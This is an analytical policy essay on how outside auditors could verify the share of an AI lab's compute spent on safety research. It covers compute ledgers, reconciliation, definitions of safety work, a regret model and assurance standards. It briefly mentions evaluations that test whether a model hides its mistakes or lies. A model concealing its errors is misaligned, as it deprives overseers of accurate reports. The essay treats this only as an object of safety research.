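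A better arrangement would probably ask for a sentence stating a job's purpose when it starts, then test that sentence against the code afterwards. The sentence would be similar to the note that the IRS required in 2001 and then dropped as too burdensome. The burden should be lighter here, because the software that launches jobs could ask for the sentence and a lab could exempt small jobs. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible for a similar purpose. A lab would then have to stop people from splitting a large job into many small ones, but the links between jobs should make that fairly easy to spot.

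AI agents may also leave better evidence of purpose than people do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems generate extensive logs and written reasoning, which makes their work easier to audit than equivalent human work. When a researcher tells an agent to find out whether a model hides its mistakes, the instruction is a dated statement of purpose. Like the chicken producer's feed recipes, it wasn't written for an auditor, though staff may write instructions differently once they learn that auditors read them.

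AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to labs' messages, work logs and code, as well as their compute data, to verify a slowdown agreed between governments. Few labs would accept such intrusive checks on a figure they report voluntarily, but an auditor of a safety share could ask for the same material on only the 200 or so jobs in a sample.

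### Is it feasible?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. One is the distribution of compute among activities such as training, experiments, internal use and serving customers, and they rate its feasibility as moderate to high. They argue that labs probably already track compute meticulously, because labs have to manage costs and plan infrastructure, and a large training run needs months of planning and reserved hardware. They expect the main difficulty to be sorting the uses into categories, and suggest one automatic classifier to tag jobs as researchers submit them and another to tag the logs of internal agents and chats.

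This is an informed guess about how labs work, without evidence from inside one. But Anthropic produced an estimate for a week in July, so at least one lab can do a rough version. Dean and Larsen published their design quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

Another measure in the same paper is the fraction of R&D spending that goes to compute. Chan and colleagues think standard tax definitions of R&D could help in comparing it across companies. The definition used for the American R&D tax credit seems unlikely to help, because it excludes chips that a lab owns, but the accounting definition might.

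### Adding up different chips

Converting a lab's GPU-hours into one unit requires a ratio between each pair of chip types, and more than one ratio is often defensible. Suppose a new chip does arithmetic twice as fast as an old one but moves data in and out of memory only 1.5 times as fast. Arithmetic speed tends to limit training, while memory speed often limits a trained model generating answers, so the right ratio depends on the job.

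Suppose also that a lab's safety teams use 50,000 hours on old chips and its capability teams use 450,000 hours on new ones.

| Old-chip hours per new-chip hour | Total in old-chip hours | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no conversion) | 500,000 | 10.0% |
| 1.5 | 725,000 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 950,000 | 5.3% |

Using a ratio of 2 instead of 1.5 changes the share more than a 10% rate of wrong labels did in the sampling example. An auditor can easily check that a lab applied its published ratio, but should also want the lab to set that ratio before the period starts.

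Models that everyone in the company uses raise a different problem. Suppose an internal coding agent uses 1,000 GPU-hours and launches 40 research jobs. Ten are safety jobs that use 2,000 GPU-hours in total, and 30 are capability jobs that use 18,000. Splitting the agent's own compute by number of jobs assigns 250 hours to safety, while splitting it by the size of the jobs assigns 100. The ledger's links allow either calculation but don't show which is fairer. The number of jobs probably reflects the agent's work more closely.

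Finally, the lab estimates how much compute sat idle. Dean and Larsen include downtime, new racks not yet in use, and spare machines kept ready for failures.

### Matching the ledger to the chips

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides verification into two parts. The auditor must check that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the lab has no hidden compute. Sampling jobs from the ledger covers only the first part. The second calls for reconciling the ledger with a total that the lab's logging system did not produce.

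Suppose invoices and purchase records show that a lab had 10,000 identical chips throughout a 30-day month.

| | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Available: 10,000 chips × 720 hours | 7,200,000 |
| Jobs in the ledger | 6,500,000 |
| Idle, according to maintenance and scheduling records | 504,000 |
| Unexplained | 196,000 |

The auditor would ask about the 196,000 hours. This test works only if the idle figure comes from records separate from the job log. If the lab counts every hour without a logged job as idle, the table will balance no matter how much work the lab left out.

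The gap matters less for a safety share than the accuracy of the labels. Suppose the lab labels 260,000 GPU-hours as safety, which is 4% of the logged total. If all the unexplained hours were capability research, the share would fall only to 3.9%. If 196,000 of the hours labelled as safety were really capability research, it would fall to about 1%. An auditor of a safety share can therefore tolerate an unexplained gap of a few per cent in the total, and should spend most of the effort on the labels. The gap would matter far more under a cap on capability research, because the missing hours would add 2.7 percentage points to a figure the lab wants to keep below, say, 15%.

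Electricity use offers another check, since a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. If a chip draws 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle, the chips in the table should use about 4.62 million kilowatt-hours over the month. If they were working during the unexplained hours, they would use another 118,000, or 2.5% more. Power use probably varies by more than that between jobs, so the meter couldn't show whether the chips were working in those hours. But another 3,000 chips running all month on the same supply would raise consumption by a third, so power readings could easily reveal a hidden cluster at a known site. They would reveal almost nothing about what a job was for.

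### Where independent totals come from

For rented chips, the best independent source is the supplier. SpaceX's IPO prospectus shows Anthropic paying $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two SpaceX clusters, according to Hill's *SpaceX IPO filing puts Anthropic's Colossus bill at $15 billion a year*. If the payments ran at the full rate throughout the third quarter of 2026 and all counted as that quarter's expense, they would total $3.75 billion, about 38% of the $9.863 billion that Sacra reported for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure. An auditor could then trace that share of the spending to one contract that the supplier had also disclosed.

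Some suppliers disclose less. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, points out that Anthropic's two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only inside larger totals. An outsider can't use those filings to check the amounts, but an auditor with the lab's permission could ask the supplier to confirm them directly, as financial auditors do with banks. The contracts fix the capacity that a lab pays for, so they help check the total in the reconciliation but not the individual jobs.

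Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. If it does, invoices for rented capacity will also cover less of its compute, and the auditor would then rely on purchase records, electricity bills and a physical count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. It says governments could start this immediately. Its high-tech alternative uses the chips themselves to verify their location remotely, which requires newly made chips or an added processor.

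The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is optimistic about checking compute because compute is physical and measurable. It mentions operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as things an inspector can examine. These describe what the hardware can do, so they support a claim about how much compute a lab has much better than a claim about how the lab divides it between safety and other work.

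### Compute on someone else's chips

Counting a lab's chips won't reveal work that it does on other companies' chips. The two weaknesses that worry Dean and Larsen most are this external compute and capability research that a lab classifies as something else. Both can happen without explicit deception. For example, a team in a hurry might buy time on an outside service without going through the logging system.

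The work can also take forms that don't look like rented compute. Lifland mentions a lab using another company's AI model for its own research, and a lab's customers doing research whose results get back to the lab. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an outside firm that uses the lab's model to generate training data, grades the results and sends them back. The lab's ledger would record that job as serving a customer. The project tentatively proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and that auditors check that use recorded as customers' really is theirs.

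A financial auditor's method for finding omitted items works fairly well for compute records. The auditor selects the lab's payments to cloud providers, AI companies and data suppliers, and looks for an entry in the compute ledger that matches each one. This finds omitted compute that the lab paid for, but misses compute that a partner provides free or in exchange for shares, so the auditor also has to read the partnership agreements.

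Once the auditor has found such a payment, the lab has to convert it into GPU-hours, and the supplier may not say how many it used. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would accept a reasonable estimate based on the market price of compute, as accountants do when they estimate the fair value of an asset. Suppose a lab pays $6 million for AI-generated data, and the auditor concludes that half of the price covered compute at $3 per GPU-hour. The estimate is then 1,000,000 GPU-hours. The lab would have to document the assumption that half of the price covered compute, because it is the weakest part of the calculation.

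These purchases complicate the earlier rule that only the organisation supplying the chips should count the hours. Under that rule, a lab could buy capability research from outside and keep it out of its own total, while the supplier reported it as serving a customer. The buyer should count capability research it pays for, even if the supplier also counts the hours.

### Rules that resist gaming

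Casper and colleagues wrote their seven principles for laws that regulate an AI model once the compute or money spent on developing it passes a threshold. Such laws give developers a reason to count as little as possible. A lab reporting a safety share also has a reason to keep its total small, since a smaller total makes the share larger.

Casper and colleagues' main principle is to count everything a project used, including failed experiments and versions the developer abandoned. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. They say that figure left out the cost of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs helped to train V3. They also criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for allowing developers to leave out discarded branches of work.

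Excluding abandoned capability runs from total research compute could raise a lab's safety share substantially. Suppose a lab uses 1,000,000 GPU-hours on research, including 60,000 for safety and 300,000 for capability runs that it later abandons. If it drops those runs from the total as wasted, its safety share rises from 6% to 8.6%.

The principles exempt the compute behind open models and datasets that a developer gets free from others. A developer may also leave out work that only reduces risks to society and does not also make the model more capable, but must give a rigorous justification that an auditor can check. This work is close to the numerator of a strictly defined safety share, so a justification written for one purpose could serve the other. The exemption would also attract the same abuse, because a developer near a threshold gains by classifying more work as exempt.

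They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can make either one look small. Data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot. A lab could similarly publish its safety share in both GPU-hours and dollars. If the two shares differ widely, safety researchers are probably getting cheaper or older chips than everyone else, which readers might want to know.

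### What to divide by

Dean and Larsen illustrate their disclosure with an invented lab that uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other R&D, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 19% for serving customers, and leaves 7% idle. The remaining 2% appears to be compute for customers whose results the lab then trains on, which the proposal adds to capability research to make 66%.

Assume that all of the other R&D is safety research. That is generous, because the category covers any R&D with minimal effect on capabilities.

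| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other R&D (4) | All compute (100) | 4.0% |
| Other R&D (4) | All compute in use (93) | 4.3% |
| Other R&D (4) | R&D (68) | 5.9% |
| Other R&D and classifiers (8) | R&D and classifiers (72) | 11.1% |

Adding the classifiers to both the numerator and the denominator nearly doubles the share. It also ties the share to sales, because classifiers screen customers' requests. If the lab's sales doubled and it bought more chips to meet the demand, the classifiers might need 8 units instead of 4. The share would rise from 11% to about 16%, even if its research stayed the same.

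Dividing by R&D has a less obvious drawback, which is that the safety share rises when a lab cuts capability research. Dean and Larsen's second example shows the same lab after a slowdown, with capability research at 19% of all compute and other R&D at 11%. The safety share of R&D rises from 5.9% to 37%, although safety compute less than triples. If the lab had made the same cut to capability research and left safety at 4%, the share would still have risen to 17%. That change would be useful to someone who cares about the balance between safety and capability research, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether safety research is getting more resources.

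A lab can avoid the choice by publishing every category as a percentage of all its compute, including idle chips. Readers can then calculate whichever ratio they want. Percentages also don't reveal a lab's total compute, which labs regard as highly sensitive.

Anthropic published no such breakdown. The earlier conversion of 6% of research compute into about 4.4% of all compute assumed that research took 73% of spending, which is Gan's minimum for everything except serving paying customers. For Anthropic, 4.4% is a rough midpoint, not a ceiling. The 73% includes free users and internal use, which lowers the true figure, but paying customers may have used less than the remaining 27%, which would raise it. If research took 60% of spending, as Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply, the result is 3.6%. Both calculations assume that the week in July was typical and that spending tracks chip time,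 which it won't if research uses cheaper chips than serving customers does.

### The same method every year

The US research credit has a similar divisor problem. The regular credit is 20% of the amount by which a company's qualified research expenses this year exceed a base. The base is the company's average receipts over the previous four years multiplied by a fixed percentage, which for older companies is the ratio of research expenses to receipts in a set of earlier years. A higher ratio in those years means a smaller credit now, so companies have a reason to count research expenses generously for the current year and strictly for the earlier ones.

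Section 41 requires a company to determine its research expenses for the earlier years on a basis consistent with the current one, so it can't get a larger credit just by counting expenses it used to leave out. Suppose a company's research expenses were 5% of receipts in the earlier years and its receipts now average $200 million, so its base is $10 million. Its research hasn't grown, but this year it starts to claim $2 million of rented computing that it had always used and never counted, which raises its expenses from $10 million to $12 million. Without the rule, it would collect $400,000 for research it was already doing. With the rule, it has to add the computing to the earlier years too. If computing was also 1% of receipts then, the ratio becomes 6%, the base becomes $12 million, and the extra credit disappears. The requirement applies even if it is too late to amend the earlier years'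 returns.

A lab that publishes a safety share needs the same rule. Anthropic left dual-purpose work out of its 6%. If it included that work next year, the share would rise even if the company did nothing differently, and readers would need a restated July figure to see why.

The ledger lets a lab restate earlier figures much more easily than a company with old timesheets can, because the lab can apply the new definition to the old jobs. It has to keep the code, datasets and conversion ratios for the earlier period, and it can't restate anything from before the ledger began. If AI systems classify the jobs, they are part of the method too, so when the lab replaces its classifier, it should run the new one on a sample of the previous period's jobs. If the old classifier put the safety share of those jobs at 6% and the new one puts it at 7%, only one point of a reported rise from 6% to 8% between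 the two periods is real.

Consistency can't remove every distortion. Chan and colleagues note that an efficiency breakthrough can reduce the compute an activity needs without reducing the activity. If a safety team could run the same experiments on half the compute, a lab that had used 6 of its 100 units for safety would use 3 of 97, and its safety share would fall from 6% to 3.1%.

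## Who decides which compute counts as safety work?

Each lab currently decides for itself. The compute ledger could record what ran and for how long, but someone would still have to apply a rule to decide which jobs count as safety work. Two proposals from November 2026 contain written rules. Both come from people who want to limit capability research, so they define capability work and treat safety work as part of everything else.

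### Any effect on capability

Dean and Larsen classify compute as capability work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also helps safety. They name four uses that clearly qualify: experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the lab to support any of this. They accept that the category is hard to define crisply, but the exact wording matters little to them as long as a lab can't greatly advance capability with compute outside it.

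The wording matters more for a safety share. In the same proposal, Dean and Larsen describe non-capability R&D as having "minimal" effects on capability, and safety uses of internal models as having no "significant" ones. An experiment on detecting lies might also turn up a trick that makes training 0.01% faster. It would be capability research if any effect counts, but safety research if only significant effects do. Almost all work on a model teaches the staff something useful, so counting any effect would push the safety share close to zero. An auditor would need a number or a set of worked examples instead of these adjectives.

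### Capability unless exempt

Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of "capabilities activities". Restricting the compute spent on them must substantially slow AI progress, this must hold even if companies reframe their work to escape the label, and reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify a given activity. They point out that the simplest definition meeting all three would count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. They still prefer to exempt some work, because companies could then use the exempt compute to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and lets more people learn what the models can do.

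Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The word "narrow" presumably excludes projects that improve a model generally and also make it safer. They would count doubtful cases as capability work. Suppose reviewers can't agree about 100,000 GPU-hours, of which 30,000 speed up AI progress. Counting them all as capability misclassifies 70,000 hours, compared with 30,000 if they all count as safety. Counting them as capability is still better if each hour wrongly admitted as safety does more than about 2.3 times the harm of an hour wrongly excluded.

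One kind of classification mistake could plausibly be worse than the other under a limit meant to slow a dangerous race. For a published safety share, counting other work as safety work misleads readers about as much as leaving safety work out, so the case for strictness has to rest on the lab's incentive to overstate its share.

A certifier couldn't use this definition unchanged, because work that isn't capability isn't necessarily safety. If a lab uses 70% of its compute for capability activities, 19% for serving customers, 6% for narrow product development and 5% for narrow safety activities, the definition puts 30% outside capability, but the safety share is 5%. Westover and Sheffield also suggest dropping the exemption for safety, for product development or for both if the definition proves too hard to apply. Without the safety exemption, a lab would have to fit its safety work inside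 the limit on capability research, and there would be no separate safety share to certify.

### The lab's own labels

Under the third rule, the lab makes its best effort to decide which compute counts as safety work, as Anthropic did with the fairly strict definition behind its 6% figure. The rule is easy to apply, but the lab can change its definition the next year, and a competitor can choose a looser one.

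### Four jobs under three rules

Suppose a lab uses 1,000,000 GPU-hours for research, including these four jobs:

- 20,000 hours of interpretability work, the study of what happens inside a model, in search of internal signals that accompany lying
- 50,000 hours training a model to follow instructions
- 20,000 hours developing a misuse classifier, a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons
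- 10,000 hours running an evaluation that stages situations to see whether a model hides its mistakes, after which another team trains a new model on the transcripts

The table applies each rule on the most natural reading. The rest of the lab's research is plainly capability work.

| Job | Any effect on capability | Capability unless exempt | Lab's own label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Safety, if the side effects are minimal | Probably safety | Safety |
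| Instruction training | Capability | Capability | Either |
| Misuse classifier | Safety | Probably safety | Safety |
| Evaluation reused for training | Capability | Capability | Probably safety |
| Safety share | 2% or 4% | About 4% | 5% or 10% |

Interpretability work looks like the easiest to classify, but its effects may appear late. A team looking for signs of lying might discover a year later that part of the model does almost nothing and can be removed to save compute. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, so the lab would have to classify the job by the effect it expected.

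The same GPU-hours spent on instruction training can improve both safety and capability. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position*, a forum post, discusses InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. According to the post, the model alone is unlikely to yield important insights into deception, but further capability work would probably yield many small ones. If so, a lab that counted any benefit to safety could label nearly all its research as safety. An "any effect" test can therefore work only in the direction that Dean and Larsen chose.

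The same classifier's compute can be counted differently depending on what text it filters. Dean and Larsen give safeguard classifiers their own line in the disclosure, so running one on customers' requests counts as neither safety nor capability research. If the lab runs the same classifier over its training data to remove weapons material, that is data filtering, which they list as capability work. But removing that material doesn't make the model more capable, so it doesn't seem to fit their general definition of capability work. A certifier should decide how to classify this filtering before a lab has a reported figure to defend.

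The evaluation shows a gap in the ledger as well as in the rules. For each use of a finished model, Dean and Larsen would record whether the results feed into training, but their log for R&D jobs has no such field. Their text treats evaluations as internal use of a model, but the invented "evals.py" entry in their mock-up is an R&D job. A lab could log the same test either way. If it used the R&D log, an auditor would have to search the datasets of later training runs to learn whether the results were used.

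The lab would also have published its share before the second team used the transcripts. It could restate the old figure, but it may be simpler to count an evaluation as safety work only if the lab commits in advance not to train on the data. An auditor could then check whether later training runs used that data.

### What a safety definition can borrow from tax law

American tax law requires companies to tie every research cost to a named product or process. A safety definition could similarly require labs to name, for every job, a hazard and a question about it that the results could answer. For example, the interpretability job could answer the question "Can signals inside the model reveal that it is lying?" The instruction-training job produces a better model, and a vague aim such as "making the model safer" would not meet the requirement.

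Narrowing a claim to the part that qualifies also works well for compute. Suppose 3,000 of the 50,000 hours of instruction training went to comparing two versions of the model, one of them trained on examples of people admitting mistakes, to test whether the examples made it more honest. The comparison addresses a safety question of its own, so its 3,000 hours would count, provided the lab wouldn't have run it anyway. The other 47,000 hours would stay out. Under the strict reading, the safety share would rise from 4% to 4.3%.

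Audits of safety compute should not adopt the tax code's 80% threshold. The threshold works when a project consists of separate activities, such as testing a design and then writing routine code, because someone can add up the hours spent on each. In most of the instruction training, every GPU-hour makes the model both safer and more useful, so no fraction of the hours belongs to safety alone, and an auditor would have to invent one to apply the threshold.

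Britain's competent professional is more promising if the reviewer comes from outside the lab and gets a narrow enough question. A reviewer could answer more reliably whether the job, as coded, could change what anyone knows about the named hazard than whether it is safety work, which calls for an opinion. For the misuse classifier, the reviewer would check whether the lab measured how many dangerous requests it caught.

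### Uncertainty, purpose and effect

The comparison with tax law is weakest on what the reviewer has to determine. Tax law defines research as work whose answer was uncertain at the outset, and an outsider can check this against papers published at the time.

Safety has no equivalent test, because an experiment on making models deceive people can be just as uncertain as one on preventing deception. A definition of safety work has to rely on the work's purpose or effect. The evidence of purpose is mostly inside the lab. Outsiders can eventually observe the effect more easily, but nobody knows it when the job runs, and by the time it is clear, other work will have contributed to the same result.

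Purpose tests and effect tests also fail in different ways. A purpose test lets a lab count instruction training as safety work if the person who launched it sincerely cared about safety. An effect test removes interpretability work from the safety share if a capability team finds a use for it, even though the safety team did nothing differently. The commitment not to train on evaluation data combines the two tests, because the lab states its purpose at the start and gives up one way the work could serve another purpose.

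### Why the line matters: Gan's model

A regulator who sets a minimum safety share needs to know whether safety compute also advances capability, and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to put a value on knowing it. His model follows one lab from the point where AI can fully automate coding to the point where it outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Three relationships drive the model:

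- Capability advances in proportion to the square root of the compute used for capability research, and the same compute achieves ten times as much at the end as at the start.
- Safety knowledge, *S*, grows in proportion to ½ + ½√(*s* ÷ 5%), where *s* is the safety share of all compute. Half of the learning at the usual 5% share would happen without any dedicated compute, and doubling the share speeds up learning by only about a fifth.
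- The monthly risk of losing control of AI is (the risk of operating at the current capability + the risk created by the latest advance) × e^(−*S*).

Adding up the risk over the whole period gives a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, with compute divided as in Gan's reference case. He takes the figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and doesn't offer it as an estimate.

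The regulator has to choose fixed shares before knowing how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in, among other things, how productive safety research is, how well its lessons carry over to stronger models, and whether safety compute also advances capability. For each possibility, he calculates a rule's regret, which is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is under that rule than if the regulator had known the truth. The regulator picks the rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

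In the main case, that regret is 5.9 percentage points. Knowing whether safety compute also advances capability reduces it to zero, but knowing whether safety research is weak does not change it. For comparison, in Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety at a constant rate within the same limits cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%.

The reason is that the regulator has promised to limit the rule's burden on customers. If safety compute also advances capability, the lab finishes sooner and customers get better models and more compute earlier. The burden is then smaller than the regulator allowed for, and a regulator who had known this would have required more safety research. Weak safety research makes every rule less effective but doesn't reduce the burden on customers, so the best rule within the limit stays almost the same.

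The result depends on several assumptions:

- Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no capability milestone may slip by more than 12 months.
- Once capability research ends, customers can use all the compute it frees.
- The regulator can't adjust the shares as evidence arrives.
- Learning whether safety compute advances capability is free, and the answer is always right.

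If customers can't use the freed compute, the worst regret is 4.9 points, and the best rule takes some compute from capability research. In the 12 other versions of the model that Gan tried, the loss from not knowing about spillover (the capability gained from safety work) was larger, at 7.2 to 10.7 points. None of the 13 possibilities makes safety research extremely unproductive, so the finding that there is no value in knowing it is weak applies only within the range he tested.

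Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the lab uses its compute and enforce the shares, and that the lab has no aims of its own, so nobody in the model mislabels a job. The 5.9 points therefore measure the value of knowing a general fact about safety research, not the value of auditing one lab's labels. An audit could still supply evidence about that fact if the auditor recorded whether each sampled safety job's results later went into a more capable model, instead of only classifying the job as "safety" or "capability".

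### When a strict rule penalises useful work

One objection to a strict rule is that it may discourage the most useful safety research, which tends to end up in the models a lab sells. Suppose a lab has to keep capability research below 15% of its compute, and a project that would teach its model to admit uncertainty needs 3%. Customers would like the result, so Dean and Larsen's rule would count the project as capability research, and it would use a fifth of the allowance. The lab might well drop it in favour of pure capability research, or choose safety research that nobody can apply.

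How harsh the strict rule is depends on how much this project advances capability. In a calculation about its own proposals, the AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety research advances capability as much as spending another 5% on capability research. Nobody has measured that ratio, but if it holds here, this project should use 0.6 points of the allowance, and the strict rule counts five times that much.

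A discount for dual-purpose work would be fairer to this lab but easy to exploit. If a lab relabelled 10 points of ordinary capability research as dual-purpose and the rule counted only a fifth of it against the lab's allowance, the lab would free 8 points for more capability research. That risk is a good reason for a strict rule when a limit is binding, but a weaker one when a lab is only reporting a figure, because the lab can list dual-purpose work separately. The example lab could report 4% for safety alone and 6% for the instruction training and the reused evaluation, and readers could see that its safety share lies between 4% and 10%.

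The AI Futures Project would rather avoid drawing a line between safety and capability research. It expects most research to involve both, and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate them because the lab knows far more about the work. It proposes that labs meet a minimum safety share either by doing research and publishing the results and code, with approved exceptions for the code, or by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. A lab that used this compute for capability research would supply all of the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if labs used all of it for capability research, and could later rise to 25%.

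This removes the incentive to mislabel, but it suits some of the four jobs much better than others. The lab could publish the interpretability work without much trouble. Publishing the misuse classifier would help people get around it, and publishing the evaluation might let future models learn the test. The AI Futures Project also worries that labs would keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to their real models. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more, but the auditors would then have to check that the lab wasn't hiding capability advances, which is close to the judgement the proposal was meant to avoid.

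As a second option, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors check that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the lab would gain by using any capability insights in its leading models. The regulator would adjust the minimum based on that estimate. This deals with dual-purpose work more directly, but the estimate would be far harder to verify than a count of GPU-hours.

### Would experts agree?

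Nobody seems to have measured how often experts agree on whether a job is safety work. Westover and Sheffield require broad agreement for their definition but offer no test of whether it meets that requirement. A certifier could test agreement cheaply by having two outside reviewers classify the same jobs independently and comparing their answers.

The comparison needs some care because safety jobs are rare. Suppose each reviewer labels 60 of 1,000 jobs as safety, but only 30 jobs are on both lists. They agree on 940 jobs, or 94%, which sounds excellent. Of the 90 jobs that at least one of them called safety, however, they agree on only a third. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, allows for the agreement that two people would reach by labelling 6% of jobs at random, which here is 88.7%:

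κ = (94% − 88.7%) ÷ (100% − 88.7%) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.47 would be a poor basis for certifying anything to a tenth of a point.

Disagreement between reviewers would also make an audit less conclusive. In the earlier sample of 200 GPU-hours, the auditor rejected 20 of the lab's safety labels. If an equally qualified second reviewer disagreed with the auditor about 30 of the 200, those 20 rejections would be weak evidence that the lab had mislabelled anything. The certifier would do better to identify which kinds of job caused the disagreement, decide how to treat them, and publish the decisions as worked examples, as the American research regulation does for web servers and paint colours. Reviewers of the next lab could then follow them.

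## Who could certify the figure, and what would the certificate say?

A lab that has published its definition of safety work can ask an outsider to test its safety share of compute against that definition. Accountants already do similar work on figures outside a company's accounts, such as its greenhouse gas emissions. Their professional standards govern how much testing they must do for each kind of report and how they may word it.

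### Three kinds of report

ISAE 3000 is the main international standard for assurance on almost anything other than past financial results. American accountants follow similar attestation standards from their professional body, the AICPA. Both allow two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the level of an annual audit, the accountant works out where the figure is most likely to be wrong, tests the records there and gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the accountant mostly questions staff and compares figures, then reports whether anything suggested a serious error.

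Under separate rules, an accountant can also carry out agreed procedures, which are tests the client accepts in advance, and report the findings without giving an opinion.

Suppose a lab claims a safety share of 6%. An auditor samples 200 of the GPU-hours the lab labelled as safety, and 20 fail the test. The tolerance is one percentage point, as in the earlier sampling example. The three certificates might read as follows.

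| Report | Wording |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, the lab's safety share of 6% for July to September is accurate in all material respects under its published definition. We treated an error of more than one percentage point as material. |
| Limited assurance | Nothing we learned leads us to believe that the lab's safety share of 6% for July to September is materially wrong under its published definition. We mainly questioned staff and compared records, and did far less testing than an opinion would require. |
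| Agreed procedures | We drew 200 of the GPU-hours that the lab labelled as safety, and for 20 of them the launch record named no safety hazard. We give no opinion on whether the lab's safety share is 6%. |

The third certificate shows an error in the lab's figure that the first omits. The best estimate from this sample is 5.4%, and the auditor would normally ask the lab to correct its figure. But the error is within the tolerance, so a lab that refused could still get a clean opinion. ISAE 3000 allows the accountant to add the tests and findings to the opinion, and a certifier of safety shares should probably insist on including them.

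Limited assurance is a poor fit for this figure because the most likely error is a wrong label on a real compute job, and questioning the people who chose the labels will rarely expose it.

An accountant can't give either kind of assurance without criteria, the rules for measuring the figure. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's readers. "Reliable" means that different accountants would get similar answers, so a definition on which two expert reviewers agree only a third of the time would fail. "Neutral" should rule out a definition that a lab wrote to make itself look good. Casper and colleagues' principles for compute accounting aim for consistent counting across companies and jurisdictions, and could supply much of what the denominator needs. For the numerator, a short description of what the lab left out,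 like the one Anthropic gave with its 6% figure, is probably not enough.

An agreed-upon procedures engagement avoids this problem because the accountant reports only the results of specific tests. It is probably the only one of the three that a lab could get today.

### What a lab would publish under VCAD

Dean and Larsen want labs to disclose much more than one percentage. In the VCAD scheme that Dean and Larsen propose, a lab would log and classify its jobs, publish a report perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify it. Each report would contain:

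- the estimated division of compute
- the methods behind the estimate and the audit
- possible mistakes, discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate
- the ratios for converting between chips
- descriptions of about 30 projects outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute

The list of unresolved discrepancies is the best idea here. A financial auditor's opinion normally leaves readers to assume that the firm settled every disagreement with the client. In a VCAD report, the auditor could disclose that it and the lab still disagree about 40,000 GPU-hours.

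The project descriptions would show outsiders what the lab means by safety work, which a percentage can't, but they are less useful for checking accuracy. The lab knows how its descriptions should sound, and even if none of the 30 looked doubtful, the error rate could still be almost 10%. The proposal also doesn't say what counts as a project. If the draw covered customer service and safeguard classifiers as well as research, only four or five of the 30 descriptions in Dean and Larsen's example would be about research.

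A two-week cycle is also very fast for an audit. If checking one job takes three hours, checking 200 jobs for every report would take 15,600 hours a year, the work of eight or nine people. A lab could instead publish every two weeks without an audit, while the auditor checks a sample of 200 jobs from each quarter, which would take 2,400 hours a year. Listed American companies already publish quarterly figures after a light review and annual figures after a full audit.

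Dean and Larsen also want each report to state explicitly that the lab isn't misclassifying capability research or doing it on other companies' chips. A flat denial is easier to prove false than an estimate. They expect a chief executive who had to publish such statements would make staff check them first, but accept that the requirement wouldn't stop executives willing to lie, or a conspiracy the executives didn't know about.

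### An error of 6% in a share of 6%

Dean and Larsen claim that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. They base this on an analysis of how labs might cheat, not on a trial, and the claim could mean several things. For the table, suppose that a lab reports 64% of all its compute as capability research and 6% as safety research, and that all of the error comes from how compute is divided between the two.

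| Meaning of a 6% error | Size of the error | Range for the true safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percentage points of all compute | 6 points | 0% to 12% |
| 6% of the capability figure | 3.8 points | 2.2% to 9.8% |
| 6% of the safety figure | 0.4 points | 5.6% to 6.4% |

The first reading seems the most natural, since Dean and Larsen are mainly concerned with capping capability research. Under it, a certificate for a 6% safety share would be nearly useless, because the lab might be doing no safety research at all. The certificate would be more useful if the auditor could show that the error lay elsewhere, such as in compute missing from the ledger. If a lab hid capability research equal to 6% of its recorded compute on chips outside the ledger, its safety share would fall only from 6% to 5.7%.

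An error of six points would also make a low minimum share unenforceable, because a lab would have to report 11% to prove that it had met a minimum of 5%. With a minimum of 25%, which the AI Futures Project would eventually like, it would have to report 31%, a proportionally much smaller increase. So a certifier who uses VCAD for safety shares below 10% needs a separate and much tighter test of the jobs labelled as safety.

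### What outside assessors have seen

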